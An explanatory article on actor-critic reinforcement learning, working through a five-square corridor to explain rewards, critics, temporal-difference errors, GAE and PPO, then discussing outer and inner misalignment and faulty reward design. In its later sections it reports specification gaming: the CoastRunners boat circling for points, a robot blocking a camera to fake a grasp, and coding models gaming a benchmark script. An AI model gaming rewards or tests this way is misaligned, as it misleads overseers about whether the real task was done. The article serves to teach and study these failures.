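# Learned critics, designed rewards and misaligned goals in actor-critic reinforcement learning

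## Reward, critic, actor and the designer's goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward, but it isn't shown the correct action. A training procedure adjusts the program to increase its total reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build champion players of backgammon and Go, to make robots walk and to choose which offers a bank's website shows to a customer. In one widely used design, called actor-critic, training adjusts two parts together, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that predicts how much reward is still to come.

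The reward is a stand-in for the task that a system's designers want done. They choose it hoping that a program that collects a lot of reward will also do the task. Whether the program does so depends on how they wrote the reward, what the critic learned from it, and what the actor learned from the critic.

### A corridor with a coin

A simple example is a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a coin on square 5. The learning program, or *agent*, starts on square 1. Its *state* is the square it stands on, and its two *actions* are a step left and a step right (a step left from square 1 leaves it where it is). The designers write a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number for what happens at each step. In this example, it gives 1 for the step that reaches the coin, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. A *reward state* is a state, or an event in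 it, to which the designers attached reward, so square 5 is the only reward state in the corridor.

The general form of this set-up is a Markov decision process. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. In the corridor, the next-state probabilities are all 0 or 1. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. It can ignore how the agent reached the current state, because that state contains all the information relevant to what happens next. An agent that sees only part of its state can't safely ignore its history.

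What the agent should maximise is the *return*, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the one after, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9. An agent that walks straight from square 1 to the coin takes four steps, collects the rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1, and earns a return of 0.9³, about 0.73. If it turns back once on the way, it needs six steps and the return drops to about 0.59. Without discounting (γ = 1), both walks would earn 1, and so would an agent that wandered at random until it reached the coin. The incentive to be quick therefore comes from the discount factor, which the designers also choose, rather than from the reward function.

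### Reward and value

Reward measures how good a single step is. *Value* measures how much reward is still to come: it is the expected return from a state if the agent goes on behaving as it does. In symbols,

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, follow π],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The corridor is small enough to work the values out by hand, here for an agent that always steps right and for one that tosses a fair coin before each step.

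| Square | Reward for a step right | Value, always stepping right | Value, tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The rewards are the same for both agents, but the values differ on every square except square 5, because value depends on what the agent will do later. Square 5 has a value of 0 for both agents because the agent collects its reward on entering the square, and the run then ends.

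On squares 1 to 3 the reward gives the agent no guidance, since a step left and a step right both earn 0. This is the temporal credit assignment problem, the problem of working out which earlier steps deserve credit for a reward that arrives late. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, describes the remedy using two terms from the control theorist Paul Werbos. A learner with a tactical objective considers only the immediate result of each action, while one with a strategic objective takes the long run into account. If the immediate feedback includes predictions of future reward, a tactical learner ends up doing what a strategic one would.

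An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out, or is predicted to turn out, than the critic expected from that state. Suppose the coin-tossing agent is on square 3 and its critic has the values in the table exactly right. A step right earns no immediate reward and leads to square 4, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.71, or 0.64. Square 3 has a value of 0.47, so the advantage of stepping right is 0.64 − 0.47, or +0.17. A step left leads to square 2 and is worth 0.30, so its advantage is −0.17, even though both steps earn the same immediate reward. For the agent that always steps right, stepping right from square 3 is still the best move, but its advantage is exactly 0 because the critic's prediction already took that step into account.

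### The actor and the critic

The *actor* is the policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions. The *critic*, also called the value function, is the learned part that predicts value. In the corridor, the critic could be a list of four numbers. In most modern systems, it is a neural network that takes in, say, the image on a game screen and outputs one number. The actor in these systems is a second network or a second output of the same one.

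Either kind of critic is an estimate and can be wrong. A network can also make errors that a list cannot, because it fits one large formula to all states instead of storing a separate entry for each. What it learns from the states the agent visits therefore also determines its estimates for states the agent has never seen.

Designers write the reward function and choose the discount factor, the situations the agent meets in training and the network architecture. Training then produces the critic's value estimates and the actor's policy. After training, the actor alone is enough to determine how the agent behaves, and deleting the reward function would not change that behavior. The critic matters after training mainly in a *model-based agent*, which predicts the outcomes of possible plans and compares them before acting. Such an agent typically ranks plans by the critic's predictions, because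 a plan has not earned any reward before it is carried out.

The actor-critic design goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson's 1983 paper, *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. Their system had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track, which could happen many steps after the bad push. One element searched for a good control rule, and another, the "adaptive critic element", turned the rare failure signal into an evaluation at every step. Widrow, Gupta and Maitra had already used the word "critic" in 1973, when they distinguished "learning with a critic" from learning with a teacher in work on a program that learned blackjack.

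Early papers use the word "critic" more broadly than researchers do now. In his 1995 account, Barto divides the critic into two parts. The "fixed critic" assigns primary reinforcement, which in an animal is whatever evolution has wired in, such as the reward of food. The "adaptive critic" learns to predict that reinforcement. Most researchers now call the fixed critic the reward function, and "critic" on its own has come to mean the adaptive critic.

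### Two learned networks that are easy to confuse

For many tasks, such as writing a good email, nobody can write the reward down. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning the reward from people instead. A user gives feedback on what the agent has done, for instance by marking which of two attempts was better. A network called a *reward model* learns to predict those judgements, and its output serves as the agent's reward.

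A reward model and a critic are both trained networks that rate how good something is with a number, and writers sometimes mix the names. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the alignment of actor-critic agents, lists "learned reward model" as another name for the critic in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). But the two do different jobs. A reward model trained on a person's judgements of recordings of the corridor would give a high number for reaching the coin and a low one for standing on square 3. A critic trained on that reward model would give square 3 a fairly high number, because the coin is two steps away. The critic's numbers also have to change whenever the actor improves, as the two value columns above show. The reward model has no such reason to change, although its trainers may keep correcting it with new judgements.

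Reward modelling appealed to Leike and colleagues partly because it separates what to achieve from how to achieve it. The user judges only outcomes, and the agent learns which steps led to them. Such a system has two learned networks in sequence before the actor, the reward model and the critic, and each makes its own mistakes.

### From the intended goal to behaviour

Put in order, the pieces form a chain:

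**intended goal → reward function → critic → actor**

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to bring about, whether or not the reward function captures it. It is the only link that exists outside the machine, and it is often vague even to the designers. Leike and colleagues say that good reward functions are hard to obtain partly because the user understands the task only implicitly. Byrnes grants that people's intentions can be confused or contradictory, but sets those cases aside because many failures would be failures under any reading of what the designers meant.

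The designers' goal can be lost at each arrow, and the corridor can illustrate every case. Suppose the designers want the agent to collect the coin. After training, they move the coin to square 1 and start the agent on square 3. The agent walks to the right-hand end, away from the coin.

One explanation is that the designers wrote the reward badly. Their code may have given a reward of 1 for reaching square 5, without checking for a coin. The coin was always on that square in training, so nobody noticed the mistake.

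Alternatively, the reward function may have been right, giving 1 for touching the coin wherever it lay, while the critic learned to predict reward from nearness to the right-hand end. On the training corridor, this critic outputs exactly the same values as one that tracks the coin, so training error could not have distinguished them. The right-hand end is then a *proxy*, something that coincides with the intended goal in training but may not elsewhere.

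The reward and the critic may also both have been right while the actor still learned the wrong thing. A critic that tracks the coin would have favoured a step right on every square of every training run. From this, an actor can learn to step right regardless of where the coin is.

When the reward function is at fault, the result is called *specification gaming*: the agent earns high reward in a way the designers did not want. Many writers call this "reward hacking", and the alignment literature uses the broader label *outer misalignment*. Byrnes describes outer misalignment as a reward function that rewards behaviour contrary to the programmer's intent, or penalises behaviour the programmer wanted. Leike and colleagues also use "reward hacking" to cover reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the machinery that computes the reward. Reward tampering is hard to place on the chain,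 since the rule the designers wrote may have been good until the agent interfered with it.

A failure is called *goal misgeneralization*, or *inner misalignment*, when the reward was correct and the critic or the actor is at fault. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) say in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it occurs when an agent in conditions unlike those of its training (*out of distribution*) still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to be optimising some other reward. If an agent jams itself against a wall, they count that as a failure of capability instead, because the agent has lost its skill. Their definition is based only on behaviour, not on which part of the agent went wrong. Byrnes places the fault mainly in the critic, because he has in mind agents that plan ahead and use the critic to judge their plans. The term "intended objective"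 in Langosco and colleagues' paper can mislead, because it refers to the reward used in training, which is the second link of the chain, not the first.

Outer and inner misalignment can look identical. In all three versions of the corridor, the agent walks right while the coin lies on the left. The two can be told apart by checking what reward the function would give at the right-hand end. If it gives 1, the designers wrote the wrong rule; if it gives 0, they wrote a good one and the agent learned something else. This test works well when the reward is a few lines of code, but less well when the reward was a person pressing a button during training, because there may be no fact about what that person would have pressed in a situation that never came up. A reward model does give a definite answer, but that answer may be a bad guess when the situation is unfamiliar. The mistake then resembles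 goal misgeneralization, though on the chain it belongs to the reward.

The losses can also cancel out. If the designers had rewarded arrival at square 5, but the critic and actor had learned to respond to the coin instead, the agent would have turned left in the altered corridor and, by luck, done what the designers wanted.

Before the term "goal misgeneralization" was in use, Leike and colleagues called part of this the "reward-result gap". Their definition uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. The gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that a perfect version of this method would recover from the agent's policy. It spans the last two arrows of the chain together, so it does not separate a faulty critic from a faulty actor. It is also broader than goal misgeneralization.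 The causes they list include rewards that come too rarely, training that stalls on badly chosen settings and agents that explore too little, and most of those produce an agent that is bad at its task, without a rival goal. The definition also depends on what "perfect" means, since many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If an agent always steps right in the training corridor, a reward for the coin and a reward for the right-hand end explain its behaviour equally well, and watching it there for longer would not settle which is correct.

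## How the critic's estimates become the actor's behaviour

An actor-critic agent learns by repeating a cycle. The actor chooses an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the training program compares this outcome with the critic's prediction. The program uses the difference to correct the critic and to make the chosen action more or less likely in future. The corridor is small enough to follow this cycle by hand. To give rounder numbers, the reward for stepping onto square 5 is now 10 instead of 1. The discount factor stays at 0.9, and reaching square 5 still ends the run, or *episode*.

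### Correcting the critic

The difference between outcome and prediction is the *temporal-difference error*, written δ (delta):

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, rₜ is the reward for the action taken there, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows, V(s) is the critic's current output for state s, and γ is the discount factor. The first two terms add up to a new estimate of the value of sₜ, made one step later using one real reward. If the episode has ended, V(sₜ₊₁) counts as 0. A positive error means the step turned out better than the critic predicted.

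The program then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the fresh one:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of the error each update corrects. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) illustrates temporal-difference learning with a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is a 50% chance of rain on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference method immediately raises its prediction for days like Monday, while a conventional method makes no change until Saturday's weather is known. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did the same in 1959, adjusting its score for one position using its score for the next.

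Suppose the critic starts at 0 on every square, the learning rate is 0.5 and the agent always steps right. In the first episode, the first three steps produce no error because the reward and both values are 0. The step onto square 5 has an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, which raises V(4) to 5. In the second episode, the step from square 3 to square 4 has an error of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so V(3) rises to 2.25. The last step now has an error of 10 − 5 = 5, so V(4) rises to 7.5.

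| After episode | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | V(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Settled | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Value travels back one square per episode, so square 1 has to wait until the fourth.

Belomestny and colleagues explain why the settled values don't depend on where the critic starts. When we replace every entry in any two tables of values with the expected reward plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next state, the rewards are the same for both tables and cancel in the comparison. The largest gap between the tables therefore shrinks to at most 0.9 of its former size. Repeating the step brings every starting table to the same values.

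That argument assumes a separate entry for each state and known transition probabilities. Sutton proved a related result for learning from sampled episodes, using a critic that computes a weighted sum of features and can use them to set each state's value independently. Neither proof covers a neural-network critic. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) saw such a critic's values become smoother and less accurate as they enlarged a simulated maze without changing the training settings.

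### Changing the actor

The second use of the error is to adjust the actor. Most actor-critic methods do this by following an estimate of the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the actor's weights so that the expected return rises fastest:

ĝ = average over t of [ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) × Âₜ ]

The symbol θ (theta) stands for the actor's weights, and π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that an actor with those weights takes action aₜ in state sₜ. The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) gives the direction in which changing the weights most increases the log probability of the action taken. Âₜ is an estimate of that action's advantage. If Âₜ is positive, the program moves the weights in the direction that makes the action more likely, and if it is negative, in the opposite direction. The further Âₜ is from zero, the larger the change.

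The simplest estimate of the advantage is the temporal-difference error. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that this error equals the advantage on average when the critic is exactly right.

Take the corridor with its settled values, and suppose the agent on square 3 tries a step left. The error is

0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71.

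The agent's reward for going left was 0. A step right from square 3 would also have earned a reward of 0, but with an error of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. The whole penalty for going left comes from the drop in the critic's prediction.

Suppose the actor's choice on square 3 depends on a single weight, the log-odds of stepping right, and the actor currently has a 10% chance of stepping left. The weight then starts at 2.20. An actor that sometimes steps left has slightly lower true values than those in the table, but this example ignores the difference. For a step left, the gradient of the log-probability is −0.9, and multiplying it by −1.71 gives +1.54. With an actor learning rate of 0.5, the weight rises to 2.97, and the chance of a step left falls from 10% to about 5%.

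### A wrong value on square 2

Now let the critic value square 2 at 12 instead of 8.1, with every other square correct. The same step left from square 3 has an error of

0 + 0.9 × 12 − 9 = +1.8,

and the same update raises the chance of a step left from 10% to 20%. The reward function hasn't changed, and the program has applied the update rule correctly. The actor has become worse at reaching the coin because one of the critic's numbers was too high.

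The program could instead wait for the end of the episode. Suppose the agent steps left, then walks right until it reaches the coin. Its rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 10, so its return from square 3 is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Subtracting the critic's 9 gives −1.71. This matches the rating a correct critic would have produced, because the calculation doesn't use the inflated value of square 2.

The one-step rating was wrong because it used the critic's estimate for square 2 in place of the rewards that followed. This substitution is called *bootstrapping*, and the systematic error it can introduce is called bootstrapping bias. More experience of stepping left doesn't help while the critic stays the same, because every such step would score +1.8.

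The critic keeps changing during training. If it updates after each step with a learning rate of 0.5, the detour to square 2 and back lowers that square's value from 12 to 10.46. The bad estimate also temporarily inflates the value of square 3, which rises from 9 to 9.9 on the step left and falls only to 9.45 on the return trip. Another step left would then score −0.04, so in this small example one visit removes the false incentive.

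An estimate that is too low is harder to correct than one that is too high. If the critic wrongly values square 4 at 5, a step right from square 3 scores 0.9 × 5 − 9 = −4.5, and the actor becomes less likely to take it. This critic can only correct its value for square 4 from episodes that pass through square 4, which an underestimate makes rarer and an overestimate makes more common. This is one reason designers keep some randomness in the actor's choices during training.

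### Why use predictions at all

Despite these dangers, learning from estimates can be better than relying on real returns, as Sutton illustrated with a board game. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. One day the player reaches a new position that leads to that bad one, and wins anyway. A method that learns from final outcomes would record the new position as a winning one. A temporal-difference method would compare it with the bad position that followed and rate it as poor, which is probably right, because the win was luck.

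Sutton also pointed out that the critic's general estimate of the bad position would be misleading if that position always led to victory when the player reached it from the new one. He thought such cases unusual. To test this, he compared learning methods on a random walk much like the coin-tossing agent's corridor, with five squares between two exits. Over 100 training sets of ten walks each, the method that learned only from final outcomes predicted the right-hand exit less accurately than all the methods that used intermediate predictions.

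Full returns are a noisy signal for training the actor. A return depends on every later action and chance event, so a good move early in a long episode may get a bad score because the agent made a mistake much later. Averaging over episodes reduces this noise, but it may take a great many to cancel it out.

### An error that cancels

When the program rates actions by full returns, it subtracts the critic's estimate V(sₜ) from the return, so the critic serves only as a *baseline*. (Some textbooks reserve the word "critic" for a value function used in bootstrapping, and don't call such a method actor-critic.) Errors in the baseline don't change the actor's expected update.

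Consider square 2, still wrongly valued at 12, for an agent that will step right from then on. A step right earns a return of 8.1 and a step left earns 6.56. Subtracting 12 gives ratings of −3.9 and −5.44, so the program discourages whichever action the agent happens to take. But the two actions compete for the same probability, and pushing one down pushes the other up. If p is the chance of a step right, the expected change in the log-odds of stepping right is proportional to

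p(1 − p) × (rating of right − rating of left).

The 12 appears in both ratings, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving a difference of 1.54 in favour of stepping right. With the correct baseline of 8.1, the ratings would be 0 and −1.54, and the difference would be the same.

Schulman and colleagues prove the general case. Write b(s) for any baseline that depends on the state but not on the action chosen there. Its contribution to the expected gradient is

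Σₐ π_θ(a | s) b(s) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) = b(s) ∇_θ Σₐ π_θ(a | s) = b(s) ∇_θ 1 = 0.

The middle step uses the fact that a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

The proof also shows that bootstrapping bias comes from the term γV(sₜ₊₁) in the temporal-difference error. This term depends on where the action led, so the critic's errors in it generally don't cancel. On square 3, for example, only the step left gets the false bonus on square 2. The critic's output also appears in the temporal-difference error as −V(sₜ), but that term is the same for every action, so its errors cancel on average.

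A bad baseline does make the updates noisier. With 12 as the baseline, single updates on square 2 are large and often lower the probability of an action that should become more likely. A good baseline keeps the updates small, so the program needs fewer episodes to find the right direction.

### Mixing rewards and predictions

Between trusting the critic after one step and never trusting it, there are intermediate choices. The program can add up the real rewards for k steps and use the critic's estimate for whatever comes after. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), the method Schulman and colleagues analysed in 2015, averages the ratings for all values of k. The one-step rating has weight 1 − λ, the two-step rating has weight (1 − λ)λ, and so on, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The average reduces to a short formula:

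Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the first error remains, which is the one-step rating. With λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the full return minus the baseline V(sₜ).

In the detour from square 3, with square 2 wrongly valued at 12, the step left to square 2 has an error of +1.8. The step back to square 3 has an error of 0.9 × 9 − 12 = −3.9, and the last two steps have errors of 0. (The program computes all four errors before it changes the critic.) The rating of the step left is therefore 1.8 + 0.9λ × (−3.9), or 1.8 − 3.51λ.

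| λ | Rating with square 2 at 12 | Rating with square 2 at 8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.80 | −1.71 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | −1.71 |
| 0.9 | −1.36 | −1.71 |
| 0.95 | −1.53 | −1.71 |
| 1 | −1.71 | −1.71 |

The program reinforces the mistake when λ is below about 0.51 and discourages it when λ is higher. If the critic is correct, λ does not affect this rating. In general, a λ below 1 biases the estimate only when the critic is inaccurate.

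In the corridor, discounting is part of what the agent should maximise. Schulman and colleagues instead take the undiscounted total reward as the objective and use the discount factor γ to reduce noise, by giving less weight to distant rewards. On that view, setting γ below 1 introduces bias even when the critic is perfect.

In the paper's experiments, simulated robots learned to walk and to stand up. The best results came with λ between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a two-legged walker. With λ = 0, the bias was excessive and performance was poor. In the standing-up task, however, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well, so some bootstrapping didn't always help. The paper considers bias a worse problem than noise, because noise calls for more samples, whereas bias can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

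Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, put the trade-off as a sum. If the program averages the gradient estimates from B episodes, the expected squared error of the result is

(bias)² + variance / B.

A larger batch shrinks only the second term. They also measured the bias directly in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with one reward at the end of each episode. They compared the direction of the average update with that of a nearly exact policy gradient, computed from about two million episodes. As training went on, updates that relied heavily on the critic drifted further from this gradient's direction than updates that relied on it lightly.

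How heavily a given λ relies on the critic depends on the length of the episode. In Wei and colleagues' 200-step episodes, the heavily bootstrapped setting corresponds to λ = 0.95. The formula multiplies λ by itself at every step, so even with λ this close to 1, the full return has a weight of less than 1/20,000 at the start of an episode. On these control tasks, removing bootstrapping altogether (λ = 1), which leaves the critic as only a baseline, changed the final scores by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the most lightly bootstrapped setting. They also compared these methods with one that has no critic, a comparison that matters mostly for language models.

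### Limiting each update in PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the most widely used actor-critic method. PPO addresses a practical difficulty with the policy gradient. Collecting experience takes a lot of resources, so designers would like to take many update steps on the same batch. But the ratings describe the actor that collected the batch, and the updates change that actor. Repeated updates on old ratings can change it so much that its behaviour collapses.

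PPO keeps track of how far the actor has moved by means of a ratio:

ρₜ(θ) = π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The denominator is the probability of the action under the actor that collected the batch, and the numerator is its probability under the actor now in training. The ratio starts at 1. The program then adjusts θ to increase the *clipped objective*:

L(θ) = average over t of [ min( ρₜ(θ)Âₜ, clip(ρₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ ) ]

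The clip function raises a ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers one above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. The designers choose ε (epsilon), often 0.2.

The step left from square 3 had a false rating of +1.8 and a probability of 10% when the agent took it. Raising the probability to 12% brings the ratio to 1.2 and the term to 2.16. Raising it further on this batch has no benefit because the term stays at 2.16. With the correct rating of −1.71, lowering the probability increases the term only until the probability reaches 8%. The minimum in the formula matters when an update has moved an action's probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of this step has risen to 15% despite its negative rating, the term is the unclipped 1.5 × (−1.71), so lowering the probability still increases the term.

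A full PPO cycle runs as follows:

1. Several copies of the actor each act for a fixed number of steps, T, and the program stores the states, actions and rewards.
2. The program computes the temporal-difference errors with the current critic and combines them into advantages by GAE.
3. It makes several passes through the batch in small random portions, adjusting the actor to raise the clipped objective and the critic to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and their targets.
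4. The updated actor becomes the "old" one, and the cycle starts again with new experience.

If the actor and critic share a network, they are trained together to maximise one combined objective, L − c₁(V(sₜ) − V_target)² + c₂S, where L is the actor's objective. V_target is the value the critic is trained to output, calculated from the rewards and, in some versions, the critic's own later estimates. S is the policy's entropy, which measures how random the actor's choices are, and the constants c₁ and c₂ weight the critic's error and the entropy. The entropy term encourages the actor to keep trying different actions.

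The program has to compute its ratings of the actor's actions before it updates the critic, because a critic that already fitted the batch perfectly could make every temporal-difference error zero, and the actor would have nothing to learn from (Schulman et al., 2015).

Because each recording has a fixed number of steps, some bootstrapping remains even with λ = 1. If the recording stops before the episode ends, the program uses the critic's value of the last state in place of the rewards that would have followed. For example, if a recording in the corridor stops just after the step left onto square 2, that step scores +1.8 at any λ, because the recording contains no later rewards.

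Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mainly because of a very bad result on HalfCheetah.

Clipping controls the size of a change, whether or not the rating behind it is correct. If the critic kept overvaluing square 2, and each cycle moved the probability of stepping left to the edge of the clip, that probability would rise from 10% to 12%, then to 14.4%, and pass 50% in the ninth cycle. The slower pace does give the critic time to correct its estimate between cycles.

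### What reaches the actor

The designers' goal isn't in any of these formulas. It influences the actor only through the rewards, and λ determines how directly. With λ = 1 and complete episodes, real rewards determine the average direction of the update. With λ = 0, the critic's values alone determine the rating of any step that doesn't reach the coin, because the reward for such a step is 0. Schulman and colleagues showed in 2015 that GAE is equivalent to replacing each reward with the temporal-difference error and discounting the result by γλ. The actor can therefore be seen as training on a second reward signal, which the program computes partly from the critic's outputs.

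The updates also depend only on states the agent has visited. Two critics that agree on all of those states give a separate actor network the same training, even if they differ elsewhere. The coin-tracking critic and the one that tracks the right-hand end agree on the visited states as long as the coin stays on square 5. Their difference would affect the actor's training only if the designers moved the coin during training.

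## Why reward states written by designers miss the goal

The designers' goal reaches the actor only through the rewards, so a mistake in the reward function affects every later stage. Some mismatch between goal and reward is hard to avoid, because a computer has to calculate the reward during training. Designers therefore attach reward to states they can detect, such as a position on a map, a number on a score counter or a reading from a sensor. A program can easily check whether a simulated coin is gone, but not whether a passenger had a safe and comfortable journey.

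### A boat that never finished its race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the best-known case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Their agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and its reward was the game's score. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress itself. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered in circles to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, ran into other boats and didn't finish the race, yet the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

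High scores and good racing go together for people who are trying to win. A small change to the corridor shows how they can separate. Suppose a token on square 2 pays 1 and reappears whenever the agent steps off it, while the coin on square 5 still pays 10 and ends the run. An agent that walks from square 1 straight to the coin picks up one token on the way and earns 1 + 0.9³ × 10 = 8.29. An agent that shuttles between squares 1 and 2 forever earns

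1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

The coin is the better choice. But if the designers raise the discount factor to 0.99 to make the agent more far-sighted, it earns 10.7 by walking to the coin and 50.3 by shuttling. Learning better will then make the agent ignore the coin more reliably.

By 2020, researchers had compiled a long list of such cases. Similar behaviour now turns up in language models that write software. The 2026 post *why do models task game* studies it mainly in DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one of the post's tests, a model must speed up a dashboard until its charts appear in under 150 milliseconds, as measured by a benchmark script. The script's reading is easy to detect, but it can improve without giving the dashboard's users what they want. Tests like this examine models after training, so they don't reveal which reward, if any, taught the behaviour.

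### How a detectable state parts from the goal

In CoastRunners, the reward used a measurable quantity as a proxy for what mattered. Leaving out something the designers care about can do as much damage, because neglecting it doesn't lower the agent's reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that if a self-driving car is rewarded for progress towards its destination and the designers forget to account for the passengers, it may learn to accelerate harshly.

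A detector can also register success when there was none. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a robot from 2017 that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model wrongly registered success.

Other rewards measure the right things but weight them in a way that suits only the situations the designers had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that designers typically picture some training scenarios and make sure the reward produces good behaviour in those. The same reward can cause bad behaviour when the agent later meets something new, such as a different type of terrain. The reward of 1 for the corridor's token has this fault. It does no harm at a discount factor of 0.9, so designers who tested only that setting would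 have no reason to change it.

### Checking the rewards of self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues looked for these mistakes in published work. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and chose 10 for close study. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so they got the missing details from the papers' authors.

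Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks for a reward function. One compares the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the higher total to the car that crashed.

Another check works out how much risk a reward function tolerates. It looks for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

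G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

For example, suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre, loses C if it crashes, and earns 0 while parked. If it crashes once every C kilometres on average, its gains and losses cancel, and driving earns the same as staying parked. A penalty of 100 is 100 times the reward for a kilometre, yet it still makes driving worthwhile for any car that averages more than 100 kilometres between crashes. Designers who would accept no more than one crash in 500,000 kilometres need a penalty of 500,000.

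A car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. The comparison is rough because it multiplies the age group's rate of police-reported collisions by an estimated 37 to account for alcohol, and because one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. But the gap is so large that a more precise estimate would hardly change the conclusion.

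Designers have a practical reason for keeping the crash penalty low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if every crash carries a large penalty, the agent may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't think the penalty should stay low. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or using a small penalty early in training and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, designers have to specify the true penalty separately from anything added to help the agent learn. The papers rarely separated the two. In 13 of the 19, the reward also included hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, and rewarding intermediate steps like these can cause other problems.

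These were research projects published by early 2021, and the results are not direct evidence about the cars now on the road. The checks can also be hard to apply. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, but called it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a domain this complex. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turned the comparison of drives into a metric of how well a reward function's rankings agree with a person's. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't match what they believe.

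### Tuning by trial and error

Knox and colleagues learned from researchers how the rewards in eight of the driving papers were designed. All eight were designed by trial and error: the researchers wrote a reward, trained an agent, watched how it drove, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied.

Designing a reward by trial and error catches obvious failures, but subtler faults are more likely to survive. Knox and colleagues found no equivalent of the CoastRunners boat in the driving papers, and they suspect that the designers had noticed any such loopholes and closed them. The process can also overfit, producing a reward that works for one learning algorithm and one length of training but fails with others. Designers often train the final agent for longer than the trial versions, which gives it time to find behaviour they never saw.

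In 2021, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and others studied these consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Their computer experiments confirmed that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings. They then watched experts design rewards for a simple task called Hungry Thirsty. In this task, an agent on a small grid has to eat as much as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different places. They found overfitting in the experts' reward designs too.

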